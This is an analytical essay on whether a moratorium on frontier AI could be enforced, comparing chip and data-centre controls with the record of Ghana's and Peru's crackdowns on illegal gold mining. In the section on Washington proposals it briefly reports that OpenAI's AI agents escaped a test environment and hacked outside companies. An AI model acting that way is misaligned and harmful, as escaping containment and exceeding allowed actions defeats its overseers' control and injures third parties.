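# Whether a moratorium on frontier AI can be enforced: evidence from bans on small-scale gold mining

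## What an AI moratorium would forbid and why mining bans are a test case

A moratorium is a ban meant to last only until stated conditions are met. A moratorium on frontier AI would stop companies and governments from building general-purpose AI systems stronger than the best that exist today. Lawmakers, researchers and AI company employees argued over versions of the idea during 2026. Much of the argument concerned enforcement, because building frontier AI pays well and better methods make it possible for more developers each year. Governments face a similar problem with small-scale gold mining, which individuals and small groups do with little capital and a lot of labour. Several governments have banned it, Ghana most fully, and left records of what followed.

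### How a frontier model is made

AI developers use graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. According to Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the memory and lithography machines those factories need.

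Cloud companies and AI developers then install the chips in data centres, the largest of which hold hundreds of thousands. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that this capacity provided as much computing power as about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips.

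Developers also need data (text, code, images, problems with checkable answers) and methods, meaning a design for the model and a procedure for training it. The model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly finds the small change to the weights that would improve performance most and makes that change, until performance stops rising. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, which developers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). An H100 performs at most about 10^15 FLOP a second. Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40% of that speed would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

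Once trained, a model is a set of files that anyone who holds them can copy. Barnett estimates that the published weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but running it, which engineers call inference, takes only a few.

### Which steps a ban could reach

Proposals differ mainly in which of these steps they would forbid. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026), David Krueger of the University of Montreal says he wants manufacturers to stop making chips that can train models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which could only run approved models. A smuggler who obtained one could not use it to train more advanced models.

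In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt new data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presented the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". Krueger thinks a halt to new data centres falls short. Under such a halt, chips already in place could still train models.

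Barnett focuses on training runs. *The Closing Window* describes a regime, following a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, in which states prohibit any run that uses more than a set amount of training compute, called a compute threshold. To enforce this, states move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They also restrict research, because better methods could produce a forbidden capability with less compute than the threshold. People could keep using existing models.

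A government can also act at release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its capabilities. Both are well-known firms with offices in San Francisco, so their compliance is weaker evidence of how an anonymous developer with no office would respond. Barnett also considers control at this late stage far harder in general, because once a dangerous model exists, enforcers must monitor every small cluster that could run it, and no state can prove to another that it has deleted all the copies.

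Data is the worst target for a ban, because text and code are everywhere and have many other uses. Some politicians would ban several steps at once. In December 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models, on new data centres and on sales of powerful chips to China (Popli 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*).

### Two proposals in Washington

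On 3 September 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level department had rules and a review process in place. Companies would then submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill therefore combines a prohibition, a moratorium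 and a licensing system, in which only approved parties may act and the state sets conditions. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

The permanent part of the bill sets a capability ceiling, a level of ability above which the law forbids AI systems. This is hard to enforce because an inspector can count chips before a training run starts, but often learns what a system can do only by testing it after training, when copies may already exist. The bill partly addresses this by requiring plans in advance. The proposal is unlikely to pass. Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF (2026), responded to the announcement by calling a ban "a profound mistake". On 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled the legislation itself, President Trump described AI as a race that the United States must win. Casar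 told reporters that some critics, including people in the industry, reject a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, but the domestic pause would not wait for them.

Employees of the AI companies had made a more cautious request in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) links that episode to the growing support for a slowdown. In the letter, reprinted in the thezvi newsletter's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories warn that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that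 competition presses every company and country not to slow down alone. They do not yet ask anyone to slow down, but they ask the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

The number of signatories grew from 1,224 in the first day or so to 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. By one early tally, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. It is less clear which policies the signatories would accept in practice. The think tank IFP finds the word "pacing" vague enough to cover many policies. Its own version would set thresholds for the riskiest automated research and shift resources to other work once a company crossed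 one. AI could still progress much faster under that version than it does today.

The letter matters for enforcement because its writers include many of the people whom a moratorium would bind. They say they want the option of a limit, provided it binds their rivals too. Governments have so far offered little support. When Amodei proposed a slowdown in September, Trump called the push a conspiracy that helps China, Chinese state media called it American containment, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

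### Would a ban hold?

Many who doubt a moratorium would work expect it to push frontier AI development somewhere worse. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, a contribution to an online debate, Nora Belrose (2023) predicted that illegal labs would form in countries that paused and train models remotely on hardware in countries that had not. Belrose also expected the least safety-minded researchers to take jobs with foreign labs, perhaps without leaving home, and legal labs to look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. These predictions assumed that the pause would not be international, since each country stands to gain by refusing to sign, or by signing and cheating.

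The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the same worry in a 2026 paper on the best timing for superintelligence. A pause might drive work underground, or toward less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states, and an exemption for national security might push it into the military. Bostrom also warns that enforcement strict enough to prevent cheating could drift toward a global totalitarian system, while anything looser would leave AI development to the states that refuse to join and to secret programmes inside those that do. He calls these outcomes "quite plausible" but does not assign them probabilities.

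Krueger and Barnett reply, in effect, that training a frontier model takes a great many chips, which are hard to make and fairly easy to find. Krueger cites an analysis he carried out with 26 other researchers, which suggests that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing AI chips. To cheat, a state would have to hide a large stock of old chips or make new ones in secret, and Krueger considers secret manufacture extremely difficult. Barnett is more guarded, noting that tracking is feasible today because most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, but that smuggling, stockpiling and military sites could put chips beyond reach.

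The 99.9% figure leaves a remainder of 0.1%, which could be enough to train a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. 0.1% of that is 20,000, which is within Barnett's range for training such a model. A cheat would still have to gather those chips in one place, or learn to train across scattered sites, and would have about 1% of the computing power OpenAI had at that date. That is little for a programme that must also run experiments and recover from failed attempts. But the world's stock of chips tripled in 2025, and if it keeps growing, 0.1% of it will amount to more chips.

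The two camps partly agree, despite their different conclusions. Belrose also thought enforcement would get harder as training hardware becomes cheaper and smaller, and Barnett concedes that control through chips would probably fail if one consumer GPU could train a dangerous model. They disagree about whether the states that matter would join, and whether they would do so before the supply of chips spreads.

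### Why gold mining is informative

Nobody has yet tried a moratorium on frontier AI, so both positions rest on a hypothetical case. Bans on small-scale gold mining have been tried, including in Ghana. Ghanaians call informal small-scale mining galamsey, though they now use the word mostly for illegal mining. Hannah Blyth, writing for the non-profit Fund for Peace, reports that an estimated 1.1 million people work in Ghana's small-scale mining sector, two thirds of them in gold, and that most of the sector is informal. Soldiers and police began enforcing a blanket ban on small-scale mining in 2017.

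| | Small-scale gold mining in Ghana | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | About 1.1 million people in all small-scale mining, some 730,000 of them in gold, on Blyth's figures | A few companies; Epoch AI treats five as the best equipped |
| Cost of entry | Low: hand tools at the bottom, a hired excavator at the top | Billions of dollars a year; OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 |
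| Physical visibility | Pits, bare ground and muddy rivers, scattered over many sites | Large data centres are conspicuous; small clusters, code and weights are not |
| Equipment suppliers | Many dealers, whose goods also have lawful uses | A small number of chip factories and a handful of suppliers behind them |
| Ease of copying the product | Impossible: miners must dig up every gram | Almost free once training ends |
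| Who profits | Miners and their households, landholders, financiers, gold buyers | AI developers, cloud companies, chip makers and their investors |

Small-scale gold mining has far more participants and suppliers than frontier AI development and costs far less to start, so in these respects it is much harder to ban. A successful ban on several hundred thousand gold miners would therefore be strong evidence that a state could restrain a few AI companies. A failed ban would be weaker evidence about AI, because it is relevant only if the cause of the failure also applies to AI. If Ghana's ban failed because anyone can hire an excavator, it has little relevance to controls on chips. It is more relevant if it failed because officials took bribes or because the gold price made the risk worthwhile. AI may also become more like mining over time, since developers who could use the consumer GPUs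 that Barnett worries about would be in roughly the same position as miners with shovels.

Copying, by contrast, makes delay more harmful for an AI ban than for a mining ban. A mining ban that comes a year late allows a year of damage to rivers but can still prevent the rest. An AI ban that comes one training run too late may have little left to prevent, since the model can spread by download. The last row also matters, though its effect is harder to judge. A mining ban deprives a great many voters of their living, while an AI ban takes profits from a few companies with the money to fight it.

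The most obvious contrast, between scattered miners and a few AI companies, needs qualification. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The range reflects uncertainty about how many of the chips sold were already running. Adding the frontier divisions of Google and Meta probably still leaves the share under half. The rest likely served smaller developers, open models, recommendation systems and scientific work, among other things. So frontier development is concentrated and chip manufacture more so, but the use of chips is fairly dispersed. A rule about training runs above a high threshold concerns a few companies, but a rule about chips has to reach thousands of operators. These operators may have no plans to build a frontier model themselves, but some might rent their machines to a developer that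 does.

Compute could become more concentrated in a few companies even as the amount outside them grows. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of world compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years, but the compute outside the two companies would also grow more than tenfold. For an enforcer looking for a hidden training run, that growth matters far more than the two companies' share.

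### Stopped, moved or hidden

A banned activity may stop, as when a miner takes up farming or an AI company shuts down its training runs and sells access to the models it has. It may instead move, which criminologists call displacement. Miners may go to another river or country, wait until the soldiers leave, or switch to a form of mining that the rule does not cover. An AI developer could train abroad, or keep each training run just under the threshold and get more out of the resulting model by running it for longer. The activity may also continue in secret in the same place, such as in a forest pit worked at night or an undeclared cluster in a military data centre.

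When a ban moves work to a neighbouring country, the work is often done openly there, and the remedy is an agreement with that country. When a ban drives work into hiding, the remedy is better detection. Hidden work may be more dangerous than what it replaced, as Belrose expected of illegal labs, but a developer who has to stay small and secret will usually also be slower. An AI ban that ended nine-tenths of the work and hid the rest could still be worth having if it gained several years, or worthless if the hidden tenth included the one training run that mattered.

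Counts of arrests, seized excavators and empty pits show that the state acted in the places it chose to look, but they are consistent with any of the three outcomes. Data from further along the supply chain are better evidence. If exporters keep shipping as much gold as before while the known pits stand idle, people are still digging somewhere. For AI, the corresponding signs would be chip sales that no declared data centre can account for, or new models whose abilities no declared training run explains.

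## Ghana's ban on small-scale gold mining and the crackdowns since 2017

From April 2017 to December 2018, Ghana's government banned all small-scale gold mining, including at mines it had licensed. The officially recorded amount of gold from small-scale miners still reached a new high during the ban, while satellite images show that miners dug up less new land, at least in the first year. Both findings are probably right, and they suggest that the ban disrupted mining for a while and moved some of it, but never came close to stopping it.

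### The task force of 2013

In May 2013 President John Mahama set up a five-member ministerial task force, which worked with the army and police to arrest illegal miners. Chinese miners had been arriving with heavy machinery since the mid-2000s. *Conflict, collusion and corruption in small-scale gold mining* (Crawford and Botchwey, 2017) reports that Ghana deported 4,592 Chinese nationals.

The campaign did not last. *For the Environment* (Hilson and Maconachie, 2020), a critical account of Ghana's military raids, reports that soldiers and police were often accused of abusing miners, looting gold and wrecking equipment, and that national television broadcast footage of this. The government also seems to have realised that it was attacking the livelihoods of at least a million Ghanaians. The task force was dormant for the last two years of Mahama's presidency. Satellite images of one part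 of southern Ghana show 109 square kilometres of mined land in 2011, 233 in 2013 and 367 in 2015. Those totals include abandoned pits, so they overstate how much land was being mined at any one time, but miners clearly kept opening new pits.

Mahama's rival, Nana Akufo-Addo, campaigned in 2016 on a promise to regularise galamsey and criticised Mahama for sending soldiers to the mining town of Obuasi. He took office in January 2017 and within months had revived the task force and offered to put his presidency "on the line" over illegal mining. A media campaign about ruined rivers had changed the politics, and the ban was not unpopular at first. In a 2017 survey by the pollster Afrobarometer, 74% of Ghanaians said nobody should be allowed to mine illegally for any reason.

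### Twenty months without legal mining

Sources disagree about when the ban began. Mining Technology gives January 2017, and some accounts don't distinguish the ban from the military operation that started in August. April is the best-supported date. Gordon Crawford and Gabriel Botchwey, political scientists who studied the campaign's failure, write in allAfrica's *Ghana's War On Illegal Mining Has Failed* that the ban lasted 20 months, until December 2018, which implies an April 2017 start. The date matters for reading annual statistics because 2017 included three months with no ban and about four more with a ban but no dedicated force to uphold it, and only 2018 fell almost entirely under both the ban and the military operation.

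The lands minister, John Peter Amewu, suspended licensed mining and froze new licences. Only 20% to 30% of miners worked in licensed mines, according to *Removing mercury, protecting people's health*, so the suspension didn't change the law for most miners, who were already working illegally. In the same article Edith Clarke, speaking for the authorities, defends the blanket ban as the only way to protect miners' health and to carry out the Minamata Convention, a treaty against mercury pollution. Small-scale miners use mercury to extract gold and often handle it directly.

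A blanket ban also makes policing simpler, because a soldier who finds a working pit does not have to check anyone's papers. But people who obeyed the law lose their living along with those who did not. Tei-Kumadoe, in *Ban on artisanal and small-scale mining*, describes Ghanaians who had to look for another way to survive, and asks why the government did not act on the environmental damage done by larger mining companies. An AI moratorium would likewise stop the most careful developers along with the most reckless.

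The government launched Operation Vanguard on 1 August 2017, sending 400 soldiers, sailors, airmen and police officers, with tanks and other army vehicles, to the Ashanti, Western and Eastern regions, where informal mining was most concentrated. If a million people worked in the sector, there was one member of the force for every 2,500 miners. The security forces made hundreds of arrests, and one miner died in an early clash at Obuasi. The chief justice set aside 14 courts for galamsey cases.

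The ban was originally meant to last six months. The government extended it at least three times, according to Modern Ghana's *Small-Scale Gold Production Dropped By Only 6% In 2017 Despite Ban*, and Mining Technology describes the October 2017 extension as indefinite. The government lifted the ban on 17 December 2018, but only for miners who had re-registered. By then officials had vetted 1,350 miners and awarded some 900 licences, according to Oxford Business Group's *Ghana lifts ban on small-scale mining*. The other miners went back to mining illegally, or may never have stopped.

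### A record year for gold

Ghana's published figures for gold from small-scale miners fell in the first year of the ban and then rose well above their previous level.

| Year | Recorded small-scale output (ounces) | Share of Ghana's gold | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,489,497 (Hilson and Maconachie) | – | None |
| 2015 | 1,025,671 (Hilson and Maconachie) | – | None |
| 2016 | 1,654,919 (Modern Ghana) | 39% | None |
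| 2017 | 1,393,395 (Modern Ghana); almost 1.5 million (allAfrica) | 33% (on the lower figure) | From April |
| 2018 | Almost 2 million (allAfrica) | 41.4% | Until 17 December |

Small-scale miners' gold output, measured in ounces, fell by about 16% in 2017, when the ban was in force for nine months. An iWatch Africa assessment published by Modern Ghana put the fall at "only 6 percent", but that figure is the drop in the small miners' share of national output, from 39% to 33%. Their output rose again in 2018. Crawford and Botchwey call that year's figure the highest ever, and an article in The Conversation gives an even higher one, 2.1 million ounces, or 43.1% of the national total.

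These figures record the gold that reaches official channels, not the amount mined, and for decades those channels took gold from anyone. Hilson and Maconachie describe how agents of the state buying company bought from licensed and unlicensed miners alike. In 2008 the official figure was 418,943 ounces. Ghana then had about 100 licensed small-scale operations and between 200,000 and 500,000 small-scale miners, so most of that gold must have come from illegal pits.

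The official figures also leave out gold that smugglers take abroad. Hunter and Ofosu Peasah (2025) cite an estimate by the non-profit Swissaid that 24 to 30 tonnes (roughly 800,000 to 950,000 ounces) of Ghana's small-scale output went undeclared in 2022. Recorded output rose by about half a million ounces between 2017 and 2018. If smuggling was on a similar scale during the ban, it would have had to fall by more than half to explain the entire increase, though a smaller fall could explain part of it. The crackdown on foreigners might have reduced smuggling by driving out buyers who took gold abroad. Traders could also have sold old stocks, or brought in gold from neighbouring countries and passed it off as Ghanaian. The gold price is a less likely explanation, because it hardly changed between the two years.

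So the record does not prove that people dug more gold in 2018 than in 2016, but a large part of the industry must have kept working despite the ban. Gold that moved from smugglers to official buyers still had to be mined, and stocks and imports would have had to be enormous to account for 2 million ounces (about 62 tonnes) in a year when nobody in the sector could legally mine until the last two weeks.

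### The view from above

Satellite images show how much land miners have stripped. In *A Sentinel-2 based multispectral convolutional neural network for detecting artisanal small-scale mining*, Gallwey, Robiati and colleagues trained a neural network on a hand-labelled sample of images to classify land in southern Ghana as mines, built-up land or vegetation. They then ran it on more than 6 million hectares, making one map for each dry season from 2015–16 to 2018–19. They checked about 570 random points on each map against the original images, and the network had correctly identified at least 94% of the mine points every year.

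The mined area grew in 2016, shrank by 6,000 hectares in 2017 and grew again in 2018. Over the whole period it rose by 15,000 hectares. In ten heavily mined western districts, the growth in 2018 was smaller than in 2016. Gallwey and colleagues see a clear link between Operation Vanguard and the 2017 decline.

Some of that dip may be measurement error. In the random check, the network slightly over-counted mines in the last winter before the ban and under-counted them in the first winter under it, though this could be chance, since the check had little more than 100 mine points a year. The rise in 2018 is also a little ambiguous, because the last map used images from a dry season that continued for three months after the ban ended. The timing still fits a real disruption, and the gold figures dipped in the same year.

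Radar provides a second measure of mining, because it passes through most of the clouds that hide southern Ghana for much of the year. It bounces back differently once miners have replaced vegetation with pits and pools. A comparison of radar images from successive years found 102 square kilometres of newly mined land along the Ankobra, Ofin, Oda and Pra rivers in the south-west between 2015–16 and 2016–17, then 60 the next year and 33 the year after that. In a test area, the method missed between a sixth and a third of the mined land, depending on how strictly it defined a change, but errors of that size could not easily produce a two-thirds decline.

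But the radar method counts only new sites, so a pit that miners opened in 2016 and worked every night in 2018 would not appear in the later totals. Miners probably opened fewer new sites near the rivers that soldiers patrolled but went on working old ones, which would explain both the land and the gold figures. Some may have gone underground, where Gallwey and colleagues note that satellites cannot detect mining. If so, the ban spared some forest and riverbank but did little to reduce the supply of gold.

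The maps also show signs of displacement. In 2017, while mining shrank overall, new sites became more common in the Dormaa area of the Brong Ahafo region, possibly because miners had left places with stricter enforcement. Operation Vanguard did not initially cover Brong Ahafo. New mining also moved north-east from the Western region into Ashanti, which is harder to explain as an escape from the soldiers because they were in both regions.

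For an AI ban, the closest equivalent of an old pit is an existing data centre. Krueger criticises a halt to new construction, under which an inspector who counted only new data centres could report a steep fall in building while training continued in existing ones.

### Soldiers for hire

Kwabena Frimpong-Boateng chaired the ministerial committee in charge of the campaign and promised at its launch that the government would not retreat. In 2021 he gave the government a report describing senior officials and ruling-party figures taking part in illegal mining during the ban. The report was not public until someone leaked it in April 2023. Crawford and Botchwey, who recount this in allAfrica, say that the government never issued a clear statement about the report and that some officials tried to discredit its findings.

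Other scandals had come out by then. Machines that the military had seized at illegal sites had gone missing. Soldiers assigned to guard forest reserves were accused of taking bribes to protect the miners inside them, and an official investigation found that police officers habitually took such bribes and sold confiscated equipment. In an undercover investigation, the journalist Anas Aremeyaw Anas caught Charles Bissue, a top official of the committee and a prominent party member, on camera. Prosecutors charged Bissue with corruption, but the case was still unfinished in August 2025, six years later.

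Crawford and Botchwey call the underlying problem "democracy capture", by which they mean that a party wins office, puts its own people in charge of the agencies that regulate mining, takes a share of the illegal profits and shields its members from prosecution. This is more organised than individual officials taking bribes. Under Akufo-Addo, for instance, a former general secretary of the ruling party ran the Forestry Commission, which has a say in mining licences. *Small-scale mining, environmental destruction and democracy capture* (Botchwey and Crawford, 2025), the academic version of the argument, adds a motive, which is that illegal gold helps to pay for elections that are close and increasingly expensive. Botchwey and Crawford think both main parties behave this way.

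Their evidence comes from interviews in two mining regions, official reports and the press, and much of it is allegations that no court has tested. It is also hard to tell how much mining had political protection and how much escaped notice. Even an honest force of 400 would have faced about a million miners, but a shortage of soldiers does not explain why seized machines disappeared, or why the case against an official caught on camera has dragged on for years. Recorded output dipped when the crackdown was new and recovered in its second year. This could be because miners needed a few months to find out whom to pay, or to learn when the patrols came. The article in The Conversation reports that miners have changed their strategy after each government intervention.

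Earlier crackdowns seem to have gone wrong in a similar way. Isaac Bonsu Karikari, who ran a mining reform project at the lands ministry, told iWatch Africa that Presidents Rawlings and Kufuor had both sent task forces against the miners, and that the miners had compromised the officials on them. *The Illegal Artisanal and Small-scale Mining (Galamsey) ‘Menace’ in Ghana* (Eduful, Alsharif and colleagues, 2020) concludes that a military approach is unsustainable, partly because government forces are themselves open to corruption, and recommends tackling rural poverty and unemployment instead.

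Of these causes, the shortage of manpower is the least relevant to AI. A government could post inspectors at every large data centre, and it could rotate them and check their work far more easily than it could supervise patrols in a forest. Petty bribery should therefore be less of a problem. But protection by senior politicians does not depend on the number of sites, and an AI company has much more to offer a politician than a galamsey boss does, such as campaign money or a military advantage that the government itself wants.

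### What the ban was for

Hilson and Maconachie doubt the assumption so far that the government wanted to stop illegal mining. They point out that scholars and donors had warned about mercury and ruined land for two decades with little response, and that Ghana's environmental agency had shown little interest in regulating small mines. They suggest two other motives.

One motive was to regain control of gold buying. Between 2014 and 2015 the gold that the state collected from small miners fell by almost a third. Officials told the two researchers that senior policymakers blamed Chinese buyers, and that worry about the lost gold became a major reason for considering a ban. The other motive was to secure land for large mining companies, which pay taxes, royalties and fees that are easy to collect. Small miners get in their way. In 2017, while small-scale miners were banned from working, the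 government awarded large-scale operators 25 prospecting licences, eight reconnaissance licences and three mining leases. It also agreed to have the military protect certain companies' sites. Large-scale licences and leases already covered about a quarter of Ghana's land. Ziaba, whose thesis compares how African governments treat small-scale miners, also sees mounting evidence that governments repress these miners to protect large companies' concessions.

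The figures that iWatch Africa obtained weaken the argument about gold buying, because recorded output had already recovered to well above its 2014 level in 2016, before the ban began. Officials may still have believed that they were losing gold, since the government claimed that illegal miners had smuggled out $7 billion worth in 2016, a number that Hilson and Maconachie themselves consider exaggerated. The argument about land rests mainly on timing, and without licence numbers from earlier years, nobody can tell whether 36 awards in a year was unusual. The government could easily have wanted cleaner rivers, more revenue and happier foreign investors all at once.

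If Hilson and Maconachie are right, though, the record output of 2018 looks less like a failure, because the government wanted more gold to pass through official channels and got it. Crawford and Botchwey read the same figure as proof that the ban collapsed. In both accounts powerful people gained from the campaign, but Hilson and Maconachie argue that the state was pursuing revenue under an environmental pretext, while Crawford and Botchwey argue that politicians and their business partners enriched themselves at the state's expense.

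The mining industry was more positive. Oxford Business Group reported that the crackdown was "widely regarded as having been successful" and quoted Kwame Addo-Kufuor, a regional financial officer at the American mining company Newmont, who called the ban "a good first step". Newmont runs large mines in Ghana and had an interest in the removal of small miners, so its approval is not strong evidence that the ban reduced illegal mining. Still, the ban achieved something by giving the government time to vet miners and issue licences under tougher rules.

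A moratorium on AI would invite the same suspicion. Leading developers might support a pause that froze their smaller rivals, and a government might impose one on companies while continuing its own military programme. Outsiders would have trouble distinguishing such a pause from a sincere one by reading its text. They would learn more from seeing who kept working during it, but in Ghana this became known only through a leaked report.

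### NAIMOS

Mahama returned to the presidency in January 2025 and sent security forces back to the mining areas. The National Anti-Illegal Mining Operations Secretariat (NAIMOS) now leads enforcement. Unlike Operation Vanguard during the ban, it has to tell illegal miners from legal ones. The work has become more dangerous, according to an essay in Kujenga Amani on violent resistance to enforcement. In 2025 a military helicopter crashed on its way to the launch of a new anti-galamsey initiative, killing the senior military and government officials on board. Rumours that mining interests had brought it down spread widely, without evidence.

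In October 2026 the secretariat's director of operations, Colonel Kwame Sam Appiah, gave journalists its results for 13 June to 30 September. Graphic Online's *Anti-galamsey task force destroys 1,970 chanfangs in 4 months* (2026) lists 738 operations in eight regions, 74 recovered firearms and more than 800 demolished makeshift structures. Chanfangs are machines that miners use in and beside rivers. On these figures, NAIMOS averaged nearly seven operations a day and two or three chanfangs destroyed per operation, much more activity than a few showpiece raids.

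Teams often burn or dismantle the machines where they find them, because the roads are too poor to haul them away. A burnt machine can't disappear from a military compound and be used at another mine, as may have happened with equipment seized after 2017. But destroying machines also leaves less for outsiders to check, so the public has to trust the reported count of machines destroyed.

Even an accurate count is weak evidence of how much mining remains, because nobody has published how many chanfangs are in use or how quickly miners replace them. If there were 3,000 in June and replacements are slow, NAIMOS has severely reduced river mining, but if there were 20,000, or if a miner can buy another within a week, it has mostly raised the miners' costs. A high total might even mean there were more machines to find. The count would be more informative if NAIMOS reported how many it found on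 a second visit to the same stretch of river.

Appiah seems to understand this. He said success would depend on whether cleared areas stayed secure, illegal activity declined, cases moved through the courts and the environment measurably recovered. The published totals don't cover any of these. NAIMOS handed its suspects to other authorities, and the important figure is how many of them the courts convict, especially after the Bissue case.

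NAIMOS has tried harder to stop miners from coming back, which is where earlier raids were weakest. Members of the public now send in GPS locations, and NAIMOS sends teams to stop mining before it starts. It also patrols rivers, and Ghanaian Times' *NAIMOS winning war against galamsey* (2026) reports that it plans to extend its river protection to two more major water bodies by the end of the year, partly to protect areas it has already cleared. "Gradually, we are winning the war," Appiah said. The rivers could provide a fairer test of that claim, because mud from a working mine flows downstream whether or not someone has bribed the patrol. NAIMOS says it will work with water and environmental agencies to assess its impact.

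## Mining bans in other countries: stopped, moved or hidden

Peru and Brazil have used soldiers and police to clear illegal gold miners out of parts of the Amazon, and both reduced mining there far more than Ghana did nationwide. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, a mining ban in three provinces, followed by a foreign boycott, stopped much of the trade in tin but not in gold, and fighting increased. Researchers followed all three cases for years, so there is some evidence of where the miners went.

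### Peru's Operation Mercury

La Pampa covers 100,000 hectares of Madre de Dios, a region in Peru's south-eastern Amazon, and lies just outside the Tambopata National Reserve. In February 2019 the government launched Operation Mercury, sending 1,200 police officers, 300 soldiers and 70 prosecutors against the illegal miners there. Mongabay's *Peru's crackdown on illegal gold mining a success but only briefly* (2023) reports that they set up three police bases and regularly raided the area to destroy equipment and arrest miners. Even if all the roughly 50,000 miners in Madre de Dios had worked in La Pampa, there would have been one officer or soldier for every 33 miners, compared with one for every 2,500 in Ghana. The state also planned to stay after the initial intervention in February, with six months of "consolidation" from March and a further stage after that, according to Diálogo Américas'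 *Operation Mercury 2019 counters illegal mining*.

Dethier and colleagues measured the effect with satellite data from 2016 to 2021, in a 2023 study summarised by Mongabay. They tracked forest, the area of mining ponds and the colour of the water. Mining stirs up sediment that turns ponds yellow or brown, and the colour fades once miners leave. Colour therefore shows whether miners are still working old pits, which the radar survey of new mining sites in Ghana could not detect. Mining fell by 70% to 90%, and miners stayed away from nearly all the targeted areas for two years. The number of ponds had been growing by 33% to 90% a year but then shrank by up to 5% a year.

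Most of the miners kept mining but moved to the north side of the Interoceanic Highway, where the government permits informal mining in a designated "mining corridor". Luis Fernández, who co-wrote the study, told Mongabay that the operation was very effective in La Pampa but had "no deterrent effect" anywhere else. Miles Silman, another co-author, pointed out that moving miners from illegal areas to legal ones is a result in itself, and blamed the government for not following through with the later stages.

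From March 2020 the police had to enforce a pandemic lockdown, and their presence at the bases shrank. Government funding to reduce illegal mining in Madre de Dios and other regions fell from 33 million soles in 2019 to 8.4 million in 2023. Miners came back, and by late 2023 La Pampa had about five times as much mining infrastructure as in 2020, though from a low base. Deforestation figures would leave out much of this return because the miners were mostly reworking old pits where the forest was already gone.

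The neighbouring Tambopata National Reserve followed a similar course. Mining there fell after Operation Mercury in 2019 and again after more military raids in 2021. During 2025 the navy withdrew special units from permanent posts on the Malinowski River, along the reserve's boundary, for lack of money. MAAP's *Rapid Expansion of Illegal Gold Mining in Tambopata National Reserve* reports that miners cleared 500 hectares inside the reserve between mid-2025 and February 2026, more than in the worst years before Operation Mercury. MAAP, a satellite-monitoring programme of the non-profit Amazon Conservation, thinks the soaring gold price probably drove the surge, but the navy's withdrawal must have made mining easier.

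The navy returned with helicopters in August 2026 and destroyed 56 motors and 78 mining rafts in three days. A large motor can bring up enough gold to cover its price in less than two weeks, according to a navy officer's figures in Jamaica Gleaner's *Peru targets Amazon gold rush* (2026). "These operations have to be permanent," said Ronald Flores, a prosecutor. New mining in the reserve fell to 179 hectares in July to September, less than half the quarterly average for the first half of the year, according to Amazon Conservation's *Gold Mining Cleared 84,000 Acres of Amazon Rainforest in Three Months*. Over the same three months, miners cleared about 34,000 hectares across the whole Amazon, nearly as much as in the previous six months.

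### The net effect of a ban

A ban's net effect is the reduction at the target site minus the activity it causes elsewhere. La Pampa is a good case because MAAP mapped the forest miners cleared at six sites in the region, covering the 26 months before the operation took hold and the 20 months after. The table uses the monthly averages in MAAP's *Illegal Gold Mining Down 78% in Peruvian Amazon* (2020) for the target and the three sites where clearing increased.

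| Site | Before (hectares a month) | After (hectares a month) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Pampa (target) | 165 | 17 | −148 |
| Pariamanu | 2.8 | 5 | +2.2 |
| Apaylon | 2.8 | 4 | +1.2 |
| Chaspa | 0 | 8.5 | +8.5 |

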